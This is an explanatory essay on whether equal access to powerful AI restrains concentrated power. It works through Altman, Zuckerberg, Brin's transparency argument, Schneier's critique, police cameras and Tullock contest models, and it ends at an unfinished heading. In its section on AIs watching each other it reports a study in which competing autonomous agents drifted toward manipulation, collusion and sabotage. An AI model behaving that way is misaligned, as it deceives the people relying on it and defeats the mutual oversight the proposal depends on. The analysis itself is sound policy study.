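# Does symmetric access to powerful AI check concentrations of power?

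## What does the claim about equal access say?

Access to artificial intelligence is symmetric when both sides of a conflict may use the same AI tool on the same terms. Many developers and commentators hold that if everyone has such access, no government, company or faction can use AI to dominate the rest. The writer David Brin made a similar argument earlier, that citizens can restrain the powerful by watching them in return. An opposing view is that capable AI is too dangerous to spread and that a few careful institutions should hold it.

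Power, in this debate, is the ability to get one's way despite the resistance of others, a definition close to the sociologist Max Weber's. It is concentrated when a few people or institutions hold power that others cannot effectively resist or remove. Checking power means preventing its abuse or imposing serious consequences on those who abuse it, while entrenching power means making it harder to remove. A tool that both sides hold may do either, depending partly on which side was stronger before they had it.

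### Who makes the claim

OpenAI's founders made this claim when they announced the organisation in December 2015. Its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, explained their reasons in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes at length. Musk said that some people favour many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman wanted AI "freely available to everyone". Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and their collective force contains the bad ones. He said many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, whereas there would be nothing to counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI.

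That answer relies on the many outnumbering the one, which works if they have something comparable to what the one has and can act together. Alexander thought it also required AI to improve slowly and stay under its users' control. If AI instead went from modest to superhuman ability within weeks, there would be little time when anybody "has" the AIs, and sharing the research would only help the most careless developer reach superhuman AI first.

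Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, described a different mechanism in a July 2024 essay. Meta was then publishing its Llama models as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone could download and run. In a passage that TIME quoted, Zuckerberg wrote that as long as everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". Altman had expected in 2015 that many actors would contain a single one, whereas Zuckerberg expected large actors to contain small ones. Zuckerberg's version relies on unequal resources, so it gives no reason to think that wide access restrains the large actors themselves. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told TIME in response that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent".

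Meta has since switched between closed and open models. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), the company kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026. In August it released the weights of a group of small models that run on a laptop and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026).

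Zuckerberg's long essay *The Future is for Everyone* accompanied that return. He argues that because people's values conflict, any single superintelligence, meaning an AI beyond human capacity, would have to put some people's values above others' and so could not be benevolent to everyone. He concludes that safety must come from a balance of power in which people and institutions check one another. In his courtroom example, a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win without deserving to, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now, when the two sides in a lawsuit often differ in skill and resources.

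Unlike the 2024 version, this one has people checking businesses and governments, and Zuckerberg wants a balance that "favors individuals". But the essay also keeps the older mechanism. It would give police and the military more compute than the people they guard against, and sometimes better models, and it would have AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models before the public sees any version. The two parts are hard to reconcile, because the computing power that lets a government outmatch a criminal also lets it outmatch a dissident. Courts and elections could keep the government's advantage within the law, but then they would do much of the restraining that the claim attributes to access. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton makes a separate objection that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds the technology and says little about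 misuse or loss of control.

Some people who fear concentration doubt that distributing models widely will cure it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published in July 2026, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski warned of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can do leading work only if a handful of private companies let them. Konwinski takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". Konwinski proposes a research commons, a shared institution with large-scale computing, state-of-the-art models, and public and philanthropic money. Even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies, Konwinski concedes, but scarcity will, he hopes, push its researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. This hope is narrower than Altman's or Zuckerberg's, because the commons would give outsiders a place from which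 to build and criticise without making them the companies' equals.

### What "symmetric" can mean

These authors mean different things by "access." The word covers at least three conditions, and a society can meet one while failing the others.

Equal availability means that both sides can get the same model on the same terms. In the forum post *Access to AI*, dmtea (2020) asked for a decentralised AI "to which everyone has equal access at the same price", worrying that a company that controls a basic tool of work can cut off a journalist who has annoyed a government. One commenter replied that the journalist would more likely notice nothing, except that nobody seemed to read the articles any more. Konwinski recounts a similar case. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems, then dropped it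 after criticism. Such a user sees the same product name and price as everyone else, so even equal availability can be hard to verify from outside.

Equal capability is more demanding, because it requires that each user get the same amount of useful work. Using the same model does not ensure this with current AI, since a user who pays for more computing power can have the model reason for longer or run many copies of it at once. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to buy more compute. According to the essay, defenders with more compute will also get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". Running a model at scale is expensive, so an auction for compute would favour whoever can bid more. In 2015, Alexander called the fear that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor "a weird concern" about software that anyone can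 copy almost for free, but cheap copying does not remove the cost of running the model.

The courtroom example requires equal effect, which means that each user must be able to get results from the tool. This takes resources to exploit access: money, skill, time, data, computing power, legal standing and sometimes force. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) comes close to this point when it says that frontier capability "is only part of the job" and that the bigger task is to turn it into tools people can actually use. Usable tools help with skill and time, but they help less with money and cannot give anyone legal standing.

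Strictly speaking, symmetric access means only equal availability. Much of the claim's appeal comes from its advocates promising equal availability and then describing a world of equal effect. Whether equal availability tends to produce equal effect is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a lawsuit, a wage negotiation and a street protest.

All three conditions also concern users and leave out the model's supplier. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that this contrast omits a third option, many competing providers. If decentralisation means only that everybody has an account, OpenAI can remain the central supplier. However, Altman, whose company sells access, does not present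 access as sufficient. He adds a second requirement, that democratic processes and not AI labs alone should settle the key decisions about AI.

### Better off, or stronger?

Suppose a tenant and a landlord company that owns several thousand flats both use the same AI model. The tenant can now understand the lease, spot a doubtful charge and write a competent letter about it. This is an absolute gain, because the tenant is better off than without the model. A relative gain would narrow the gap between tenant and landlord. Only relative gains matter for power, because getting one's way against resistance depends on how strong the resistance is.

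An example with invented numbers shows how a tenant can contest more charges and still pay more. Before AI, the landlord adds ten doubtful charges a year to the tenant's bill. The tenant finds the time to contest one, successfully, and pays nine. With AI, the tenant successfully contests three in every ten and, if nothing else changes, pays seven. But the landlord has the model too and uses it to search the lease for things to bill, so the charges rise to twenty. The tenant now contests six and pays fourteen.

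Much of the case for wide access rests on absolute gains. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the electrification of rural America and note that average lifespan had risen by about 23 years by the end of the twentieth century. Longer lives are a very good reason to spread a technology, but they don't show whether farmers gained any power relative to the electric company. A population can also grow healthier and richer under a government it cannot remove.

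An absolute gain for the weaker party is also a relative gain in one common situation, when a contest has a threshold that only the stronger party could already meet. For example, a landlord with a legal department could always submit a properly completed claim to a court that will consider any such claim. If AI lets a tenant do so for the first time, the gap between them narrows even though both use the same tool, because the landlord didn't need help meeting that threshold.

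### From tool to consequence

Access to powerful AI checks a stronger party only if four things happen in order. First, a weaker party gets the AI. Second, that party uses it to learn or do something. Third, the result reaches an enforcer, which is a body that can impose a consequence, such as a court, prosecutor, regulator, employer or electorate. Fourth, the enforcer imposes a consequence.

Suppose the tenant has moved out and the landlord has kept the deposit, citing damage that was there from the start. The first link in the chain can fail if the tenant reaches the free model's usage limit halfway through a long file of correspondence, or if the provider suspends the account. The second can fail because only the landlord has the move-in inspection report, so the tenant can't show it to the model. The model may also misstate the local rules, and a tenant without training may not catch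 an error that the landlord's lawyer would.

The obstacles at the third link have little to do with intelligence. The lease may send disputes to private arbitration, the filing fee may be a large part of the deposit, and the hearing may fall on a working day. Even if the tenant wins, the landlord may not pay, or may pay this one deposit and keep withholding other tenants' deposits. A tenant who still lives in the building also has to worry that the landlord won't renew the lease.

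The chance of a consequence is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose the tenant is certain to have the tool, the model finds a sound case eight times in ten, half of the sound cases reach a court, and half of those end in a payment that hurts. The chance of a consequence is then 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in five. Better access cannot raise that figure, because the tenant already has the tool. A better model could raise the 0.8, and perhaps the chance of reaching a court if it also prepares the filing. The last number depends on the court and its powers of collection.

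The chain would be too strict a test without two qualifications. First, a check can work without anyone going through every link. A landlord who expects to lose in court may return the deposit on receiving the first letter, but only if the later links are sound enough to make the threat believable. Second, some kinds of protection need no outside enforcer. Zuckerberg gives the example of computer security, where if everyone has expert AI, everyone can find and repair the flaws in their own systems. The claim is stronger in such cases than in court because repairing a flaw keeps intruders out directly, at least when defenders can make the repair before attackers find the same flaw.

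The landlord can use the same model to draft eviction papers, and at each step also has the help of staff, records and a lawyer who knows the court. Symmetric access makes both sides more capable, so the weaker side gains power only if it improves more than the other.

### Why police cameras are a useful comparison

In policing, a new tool spread to both sides of a very unequal relationship. Police departments issued body-worn cameras to officers during roughly the same years in which bystanders acquired smartphones that could record video. Researchers have studied the officers' cameras by randomly assigning which officers or shifts would wear one, then comparing complaints and uses of force. Random assignment matters because officers who volunteer for a camera may differ from those who do not. The four links are also easy to tell apart in this case: someone has a camera, it records the event,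 the footage reaches a prosecutor or a police chief, and the officer faces a consequence or does not. Access is still unequal in one instructive way, because the police department normally holds the footage from its own officers' cameras.

The comparison is weak in one important respect, because AI can act as well as record. Zuckerberg describes a personal agent that will "work 24/7 on your behalf", but an agent that works for a tenant can also work for a landlord, a police department or a ministry. Two cameras pointed at the same arrest capture much the same thing, whoever paid for them, and the hundredth adds almost nothing. With AI, the side that buys a hundred times the computing power may get a good deal more for it. We can therefore learn more from camera studies about the later links than about the earlier ones. If an enforcer does nothing about clear footage of misconduct, a well-drafted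 complaint to the same enforcer is unlikely to do better. Findings that cameras restrained officers apply less easily to a contest in which both sides' tools can act and one side can afford to run far more of them.

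## Does mutual transparency restrain the powerful?

The argument for giving everyone access to a powerful tool predates today's AI chatbots. The science fiction novelist David Brin made it about cameras and databases in a 1996 Wired article and his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. Brin argued that surveillance would spread regardless of the law, so a society could choose only who was allowed to watch. He hoped for "reciprocal accountability", in which everyone can observe and criticise everyone else, including the powerful.

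### Two cities with the same cameras

In his opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, Brin imagines two cities a decade or two in the future. Tiny cameras cover every street in both, and street crime has nearly vanished. In one city, the pictures go only to police headquarters, where officers scan them for offences and perhaps for dissent. In the other, anyone can view any camera on a wristwatch screen. A woman out late checks that nobody is waiting round the next corner. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter follows procedure carefully because strangers may be watching. The public can also see inside police headquarters, including the room where officers run the cameras.

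The open city has symmetric access in the strict sense, and Brin describes its police as "efficient, respectful, and above all accountable". But being watched restrains the arresting officer only if an enforcer acts on what viewers see, and Brin assumes in his allegory that one will.

Brin offers no third city without cameras because he thought it was too late for one. In about a decade, Britain had gone from sixty police cameras in the town of King's Lynn to more than 300,000 nationwide. Borrowing a line from the novelist Robert Heinlein, he suggested that privacy laws might only "make the bugs smaller". He argued that the rich, the police and the technically skilled "will always have an advantage" in the contest between hidden cameras and the devices that detect them. Brin's case therefore starts from unequal power. A ban on surveillance would mainly restrict the weak, because the powerful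 can evade it.

### Why people might behave better when watched

Brin's restaurant analogy is meant to show that openness can protect privacy as well as threaten it. Diners in a crowded restaurant could stare at one another but seldom do, partly because others would notice, and being caught staring is more embarrassing than being seen with food in one's teeth. If the law required paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole in one and watch without risk of being caught.

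Mutual transparency restrains people who can embarrass each other about equally. Suppose a diner caught staring at another is that person's landlord. Getting caught does the landlord very little harm, and the tenant may decide not to object.

Brin's idea of "accountability arenas" explains the mechanism better than the two cities do, because it makes clear who will do the watching. In *Akademos*, a short essay on the book's themes, he names four arenas: science, justice, democracy and free markets. People hate criticism, and leaders hate it most, but rivals are happy to point out each other's mistakes. A scientist tries to refute a competitor's theory, and a defence lawyer looks for holes in the prosecution's case. Nobody has to be impartial or public-spirited, so long as each side wants to win and can get the facts.

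Arenas also have rules and people who apply them. Without a judge, a trial would be an argument that the stronger party could walk away from. Brin accepts this, writing in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that competition soon breaks down unless somebody makes rules for it. But in 1998 he did not think formal rules were enough. He noted that nearly every new Latin American nation copied the checks and balances of the United States in the early nineteenth century, and that none stayed consistently free. He credited the difference to a North American popular culture that teaches suspicion of authority. The comparison is brief and omits factors such as wealth and war, but it shows that his position differs from the view that access alone is enough to restrain the powerful.

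Five years after Brin's book, Steve Mann, Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman (2003), in *Sousveillance*, named the practice of watching from below, using the French *sous*, "below", and *veiller*, "to watch". Their best-known example was George Holliday's videotape of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. Like Brin, they distrusted privacy regulation, because it leaves the recordings with outside bodies that individuals have little power over. They wanted instead to make the watcher and the watched more equal.

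Mann, an engineer who built wearable computers, tried mutual transparency in 2001 with his students in five public performances in the shopping district of a Canadian city. In some of them, the performers wore cameras into shops that were recording customers. Staff who could see the camera often responded with countermoves. The performances were demonstrations without a control group, but the setting shows why giving both sides cameras need not make them equal. A shop can forbid photography and ask a customer to leave, but a customer who objects to the shop's cameras can only leave. The clerk whom the customer films also probably had no say in whether the shop installed cameras.

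### The police officer and the doctor

The best-known attack on Brin's idea is Bruce Schneier's essay *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008). Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, says that when one person tells another a secret, the listener gains some power over the teller. The listener can restore the balance by sharing a similar secret. Schneier argues that this trade fails when the two had very different amounts of power to start with.

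Schneier's main example is a police officer who stops someone and demands identification. With a name, the officer can search police databases, open a record on the person or add the person to a terrorist watch list. The person can ask for the officer's identification too, but can't use it to search those databases or create a record. Schneier's other example is a doctor who tells a patient to undress, where it would make no sense for the patient to tell the doctor to undress first.

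Schneier argues more generally that new information is worth more to whoever already has more power, and he compares existing power to an exponent in the equation for the information's value. He concludes that laws forcing openness on government are generally good because they reduce the power gap between government and the public, while laws forcing it on ordinary people are generally bad because they widen the gap. He would therefore put cameras in interrogation rooms and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and he opposes the National Security Agency's warrantless eavesdropping.

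*In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin's reply the same year, replaces "information" with "secrets" in Schneier's sentence about power and information. The powerful get more out of secrets too, and Brin thinks they can exploit that advantage most in a society full of secrets. He also expects that elites would decide who counts as a dangerous elite and so deserves exposure, and that they would then use every exception.

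The rest of Brin's reply describes how weak parties have coped with strong ones before. One method is to set elites against each other, such as unions against management, regulators against moguls, and tort lawyers (who sue over injuries) against very large corporations. The other is for weaker parties to pool their resources. Brin writes that citizens who join a campaigning organisation "increase their common 'Schneier exponent'" and can use information that would be of little use to any one of them.

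### Where Brin and Schneier differ

Brin and Schneier both want the public to see what officials do, and Brin remarks that Schneier ends his essay by praising citizens who record the police. They disagree mainly about ordinary people's privacy, which Schneier wants to protect. Brin values privacy too, and would keep psychiatric records and the addresses of women's shelters secret because disclosure could do harm. But he doubts that citizens can keep much else from the powerful, and challenges Schneier to name a time "when elites let themselves be blinded".

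Much therefore depends on whether laws can stop a powerful body from collecting information it wants. When Schneier reposted the essay on his blog as *Privacy and Power*, an anonymous reader challenged Brin's view by asking why, if we can trust a government to open all its files, we can't trust it to respect our privacy. Brin's answer in *Akademos* is that people can confirm what they know much more easily than they can confirm that somebody else doesn't know it. For example, a citizen can check that a camera feed works but not that the police have deleted a photograph.

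That is a good reason to prefer a right to see over a promise not to look, but citizens can use the right only on records they know about. People in the open city can watch the camera control room but cannot tell whether there is another one across town. A government strong enough to break privacy laws in secret could also break openness laws in secret. Brin's inevitability premise therefore counts against both remedies, but he applies it only to privacy.

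Other readers of the blog argued about the police stop. One, signing as Karellen, said that a transparent society would log every search the officer made and let the driver, or anyone else, look for a pattern of abuse. Another, jed, pointed out that the officer can also make arrests and has a budget behind him. Both are right, because the log would equalise what each side knows but would not let the driver detain the officer. It would help only if a newspaper, court or police department acted on what it revealed.

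Openness also shifts power between citizens. A reader called Infosponge gave the example of someone who is gay or an atheist in a conservative religious town. Everyone there may be equally visible, but the majority has nothing comparable to reveal. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of a talk, *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, Brin recognises this danger and hopes for a culture that dislikes nosiness more than nonconformity. Such a culture would help, but it is least likely where minorities most need it. Paul Gowder argued in *The Transparent Society By David Brin* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 1999) that the intended readers of Brin's book were also the most likely to gain from its policies, and that Brin misjudged how much power corporations and governments have.

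Schneier's own principle is closer to an assumption than an argument, and his examples support something narrower than the exponent he asserts. The officer gains more from a name because the officer has databases and legal powers, which shows that information is worth more to someone who can act on it. The doctor's case has little to do with domination, since the patient undresses to get treatment and would learn nothing if the doctor undressed too. Another case in the essay counts against the principle. A teenage defendant secretly recorded his interrogation and got a better plea offer, and prosecutors charged the detective with perjury. The teenager was much the weaker party, but he could put his recording before a court. The exponent fits contests in which each side must use information by its own means, but it fits badly where an independent enforcer will act for whoever brings the evidence.

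Brin's reply requires giving up the simplest claim about access, that an equal right to see is enough. If citizens need organisations and rival elites before they can use what they see, access is only one of several things they need. Brin could fairly say that he never thought access alone was enough, since *Akademos* already grants that "elites will always have some advantages". He could add that openness makes pooling easier, because a group campaigning against a polluter needs to know what comes out of the pipe.

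The other ingredients can be scarce. An organisation takes time and money to run, and people who each lose a little, such as tenants who each face one doubtful charge, may never form one. Rival elites help the weak only while their interests coincide. A tort lawyer, for example, will want a case that pays, and a regulator may hope to work for the industry later. Brin himself concedes that elites "keep rediscovering tricks of secret collusion".

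### AIs that watch each other

Brin now applies the same idea to AI, most fully in *AIlien Minds*, published in March 2026 and revised almost monthly since. He begins, as he did with cameras, by arguing that nobody can stop the technology. In an excerpt that Metro Silicon Valley printed as *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, he grants that one scientific moratorium worked, the pause in genetic engineering that biologists agreed to in 1975. It held because the important laboratories were few, known to one another and open about their work. Brin thinks AI meets none of these conditions and that a forced pause would drive researchers into secret laboratories. He may overestimate the number of important laboratories, since few organisations can pay to train a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), but his point about secrecy is harder to answer.

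If nobody can stop powerful AIs, Brin wants many of them, competing under rules and exposing each other's misconduct. In a January 2026 statement for the study *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, he compares this with rivalry between lawyers, businesses or scientists, and calls it "the only method that ever tamed human predators". His post *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds* (2026) includes a summary of the book's proposals by the AI model Claude, which Brin calls accurate. The summary divides the proposals into three parts. The first, which Brin calls individuation, is to give distinct and lasting identities to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. The second is to give the agents incentives to police each other. The third is to test their claims in formal contests, or "disputation arenas", modelled on courtrooms and scientific review.

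Individuation comes first because an agent that can shed its identity has no reputation to lose. According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin would require every agent to have a unique digital licence. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article on the Institute for Law & AI's site, explains that this is difficult because AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often several instances running on more than one model. The article distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into lasting units with stable goals. A licence might be enough to find the owner of a misbehaving agent, but Brin's scheme also needs thick identification, because only a lasting agent can care about its own record.

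The agents must also stay rivals. Brin expects AIs to grasp the idea of separate units easily, and thinks the hard part will be keeping them separate so that they "truly and sincerely compete". He has since reported, in a March 2026 blog post, that a study called "Agents of Chaos" found that autonomous agents in competitive settings drifted towards manipulation, collusion and sabotage, which he calls "evolution in action". If his account is right, the finding is a problem for his proposal, because competition would give the agents a reason to cheat as well as to expose cheating. Which incentive is stronger would depend on the rules and on who enforces them.

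Symmetric access might even hinder Brin's proposal, which needs AIs that differ enough to catch each other's errors. If a landlord, a tenant and the court's clerk all rely on one company's model, they may all miss the same errors, and the company can change the model for all three at once.

The role of ordinary people has also changed, since in the open city they did the watching. In an earlier statement that the Foresight Institute quotes, Brin imagines humans who "peer upward" at a great diversity of minds holding each other to account, with people included in the process "to whatever extent we are capable". This is the method of setting elites against each other, with AIs as the elites. It protects people only if some of those AIs have a reason to take their side.

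### AI as an amplifier of power

Schneier returned to unequal power in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), which he wrote with the data scientist Nathan Sanders. In an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen about the book, Sanders calls AI a "power magnifying technology" because it carries out one person's commands with more speed, scale, scope and sophistication than a human could. Weak and strong parties both benefit, but the strong have many advantages that help them magnify their power the most.

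Sanders gives the example of Dubai's ruler, who has promised to use AI to draw up a comprehensive plan for legislation. However good the next version of ChatGPT is, Sanders says, "I can't use it to do that." He could get a draft statute from it in minutes, but he has no authority to enact one. Schneier gives the example of tax fraud in *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, an interview with Big Think. AI can help people commit it, and the amount they can hide is roughly proportional to their income. These examples are more persuasive than the exponent of 2008 because each shows what the weaker party lacks.

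In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, Schneier and Sanders also describe how AI could remove a check on leaders inside government. New leaders find it hard to impose their will on a large civil service, whose many layers of staff can slow or resist an order. If AI systems do that staff's work, a leader can change what the government does by changing the systems' instructions. Giving every citizen a chatbot would not restore this check, because it depends on having human officials who might refuse an order.

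Sanders worries that if whole political factions refuse to use AI, their opponents will have abilities that they lack. He advises people to organise and to use AI to do it better. Legislators in Massachusetts file about 8,000 bills a year, and he has worked on a tool that helps campaigners there find the ones that matter to them and understand the legal language. Schneier and Sanders also point to the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which won members protection against replacement by AI and guarantees that they could use it themselves. The writers got those terms by jointly refusing to work until they had a deal, so the strike is an example of pooling more than of access. Sanders's advice is close to the reply Brin gave when Schneier, now Sanders's co-author, dismissed mutual disclosure as a myth.

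Schneier and Sanders are more specific than Brin about what should accompany access to AI. For the courts, they call for more spending on public defenders, so that poor defendants do not end up with overworked lawyers and weak AI. They also want to discourage a flood of automated lawsuits, liens and evictions, perhaps with a filing fee that rises as the same party files more cases. A landlord company with several thousand flats would then pay more for its hundredth eviction case than a tenant pays for a first claim, even if both could use the same AI on the same terms.

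## When does the same tool narrow a gap, and when does it widen it?

Schneier holds that new information is worth more to whoever already has power, while Brin replies that weaker parties can pool what they have. We can express both ideas mathematically with a simple formula from the economics of conflict. The formula can distinguish the kinds of shared tool that help a weaker party from the kinds that leave it no better off, or worse off, though it cannot predict what AI will do.

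### Tullock's contest function

The economist Gordon Tullock published the formula in 1980 in work on rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a privilege instead of producing something. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) quote his view that the setting resembled a court trial or "any other two-party conflict". Economists have since applied the formula to lobbying, research races and elections.

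One side spends effort x and the other spends effort y. The side spending x wins with probability

p = xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

and the other side wins with probability 1 − p. Effort can be money, hours of work or anything else that improves a side's chances, as long as both sides count it in the same units. The exponent r is a positive number that measures how decisively greater effort wins. If r is close to zero, the contest is nearly a coin toss whatever the two sides spend. If r is 1, each side's chance equals its share of the total effort. If r is very large, the side that spends more almost always wins.

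Suppose a tenant can put 10 units of effort into a dispute over a deposit, the landlord company can put in 100, and r is 1. The tenant's probability of winning, p, is 10/110, or 9.1%. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that p can also stand for the share of a prize each side takes when they divide it, so the odds matter even if the case never reaches a judge. For a $1,000 deposit, a 9.1% chance is worth about $91 before costs, and the landlord has little reason to offer much more in a settlement.

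The table changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Tenant's effort | Landlord's effort | r | Tenant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100 | 1 | 9.1% |
| AI multiplies both efforts by 5 | 50 | 500 | 1 | 9.1% |
| AI adds 50 to each effort | 60 | 150 | 1 | 28.6% |
| AI multiplies the tenant's effort by 2 and the landlord's by 5 | 20 | 500 | 1 | 3.8% |
| Greater effort wins more decisively | 10 | 100 | 2 | 1.0% |
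| AI multiplies both efforts by 10, but effort above 100 is useless | 100 | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| Ten tenants pool their efforts | 100 | 100 | 1 | 50% |

### What the cases mean for AI

If AI makes every hour of work five times as productive, both sides get five times as much done and the odds stay the same. The tenant and the landlord both write better letters. A better model that multiplied everyone's effort by 50 instead of 5 would not help the tenant either.

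AI works more like an addition when it supplies a skill the user lacks. Suppose it gives everybody a basic level of legal competence worth 50 units. The tenant's chance then triples, because 50 units is a much larger increase relative to the tenant's 10 than to the landlord's 100. If the landlord's lawyers already have that competence, only the tenant's effort rises, and the tenant's chance is 60/160, or 37.5%. A smaller addition helps less, and 5 units for each side would raise the tenant's chance only to 12.5%.

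The landlord can also buy more computing power, so suppose the same model multiplies the landlord's effort by 5 and the tenant's by 2. The tenant's chance falls to 3.8%, well below what it was before either side had AI.

Real AI probably both multiplies effort and adds a fixed amount of competence. If it multiplies the tenant's effort by 2 and the landlord's by 5, then adds 50 units to each, the tenant has 70 units against 550 and wins 11.3% of the time, slightly more often than without AI. But if the landlord's multiplier rises above 6.5 while the tenant's stays at 2, the tenant is worse off than before AI. A free model for everyone can therefore help weaker parties for a while, then stop helping them as richer users buy more computing power, even if the free model never gets worse.

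The exponent r describes the contest, not the tool. It is high in winner-take-all contests, such as a tender in which the slightly better bid gets the whole contract. The tenant's chance falls to 1.0% if r is raised to 2 and rises to 24% if r is lowered to 0.5. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) describes a derivation by the economist Hao Jia in which a higher r means less noise in the choice of a winner. Noise helps a party that would usually lose on effort. If AI made judges or buyers more consistent in rewarding the better-prepared side, they might see that as an improvement, but it would hurt whoever could prepare less.

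Some tasks, such as completing a claim form, have a ceiling beyond which more effort achieves nothing. Suppose 100 units of effort are enough for a perfect form. If AI multiplies effort by 10, the tenant goes from 10 units to 100 and the landlord from 100 to 1,000, but the landlord's extra 900 units are wasted, so the odds become even. A multiplier of 5 only partly closes the gap, because the tenant has 50 useful units to the landlord's 100 and wins a third of the time. But the landlord may put the spare effort into something without a ceiling, such as searching the lease for further charges.

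Ten tenants who pool their efforts match the landlord without any change in the tool. AI could make pooling easier by helping tenants find one another and sort their documents. Partial pooling also helps. Four tenants together win 28.6% of the time, as often as one tenant does when both sides gain 50. If ten tenants join but lose a third of their effort to organising, they still win 40% of the time. Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that members of a group may also fight one another over how to divide what they win. Landlords can pool too, and ten of them against ten tenants would bring the tenants' chance of winning back to 9.1%.

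The landlord also has an advantage of scale. Pooling helps the tenants because the landlord could otherwise bring all 100 units against each of them in turn. If all ten tenants sued separately in the same week and the landlord had to spread the 100 units across the cases, each side would have 10 units in each case. AI might make it easier for tenants to sue at the same time, but it might equally let the landlord fight all ten cases at full strength.

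### When the judge is not neutral

Effort is only part of what persuades a court. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, add two numbers to the formula, each between 0 and 1, where one half means no advantage to either side. The first measures how strongly the process of producing evidence favours a given side. A process that tends to uncover the truth favours whichever side is right. The second measures the decision-maker's leaning before hearing the case.

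Suppose the tenant is right about the deposit and this is easy to prove, so the evidence number is 0.9 in the tenant's favour. The tenant's 10 units then count as 9, and the landlord's 100 count as 10. With a neutral judge, the tenant wins 9/19 of the time, or 47%, which is nearly as good as pooling with nine neighbours. If the judge initially favours landlords, with a number of 0.2 for the tenant, the chance drops to 18%. A court that is good at finding the truth can therefore make up for most of a tenfold gap in effort, but a judge's bias can undo much of that benefit.

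Skaperdas and Vaidya cite research on regulators who came to share the outlook of the financial and pharmaceutical companies they supervised, and expect this kind of capture to matter even more in regulating AI. A party with ample resources and the decision-maker's sympathy can beat an opponent who is telling the truth.

### Schneier's exponent

Schneier gives no numbers for the exponent that stands for existing power. Suppose two parties each have 2 units of information and a new tool doubles that to 4. For a party with an exponent of 1, the value of the information rises from 2 to 4, a gain of 2. For a party with an exponent of 3, it rises from 8 (2³) to 64 (4³), a gain of 56, which is 28 times the weaker party's gain.

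This exponent can differ between the parties, whereas both sides of a contest share Tullock's r. The general contest in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) allows for Schneier's version because each contestant has its own multiplier and exponent. Multiplying both sides' information by the same amount leaves the weaker party's chance of winning unchanged if the exponents are equal, but lowers it if the stronger party's exponent is larger. With the numbers above, the weaker party starts with 2 against 8 and wins 20% of the time. After both sides' information doubles, it has 4 against 64 and wins 5.9% of the time.

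But an exponent of 3 is a strong assumption, because it means that each further piece of information is worth more than the last. Often each piece is worth less. A landlord who already has a tenant's name, income and payment record learns little useful from a tenth database. With an exponent of one half, doubling the landlord's information from 2 to 4 would add only about 0.6 to its value. Schneier's police officer probably has a high exponent at first, since the officer can use a name to search many databases at once, but that does not show that the exponent stays high.

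### If the difference matters and not the ratio

In Tullock's formula, the outcome depends on the ratio between the two sides' efforts, so multiplying both by the same factor has no effect. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the efforts. Under that formula, multiplying both by the same factor widens the gap, while adding the same amount to both has no effect.

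Suppose we set this second formula so that efforts of 10 against 100 again give the tenant a 9.1% chance. Adding 50 to each side leaves the difference at 90 and the chance at 9.1%, so universal basic competence no longer helps. Doubling both efforts raises the difference to 180 and cuts the tenant's chance to 1.0%. Pooling and ceilings still make the two efforts equal, which gives even odds under either formula.

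Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited conflicts under nearly ideal conditions, with full information and no place to hide. He thought the difference formula suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and a victor who tires, where even a side that spends nothing keeps something. He was describing battles but expected similar formulas to hold for lawsuits and political campaigns. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2007 that they knew of no empirical estimates of such formulas. The case for a common floor of competence is therefore less secure than the case for pooling.

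In Tullock's formula, extra effort by the side that is ahead also makes the other side's effort less effective, whatever the value of r. Sorokin and Matros call this suppression. When the landlord spends 100, one more unit of effort raises the tenant's chance of winning by about 0.8 percentage points. When the landlord spends 200, one more unit raises it by less than 0.5 points.

Some real contests work the other way. Sorokin and Matros describe two companies racing to invent something where patents are weak. The leader's discoveries leak out through imitation and staff who change jobs, which makes the follower's research more productive. Open-weight models might have a similar effect among AI developers, since a rival can build on what the leader publishes. In another of their examples, news outlets that want an exciting election have reason to scrutinise whichever candidate is ahead. Outlets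 that depend on favours from the winner have reason to side with the leader instead.

### The paradox of power

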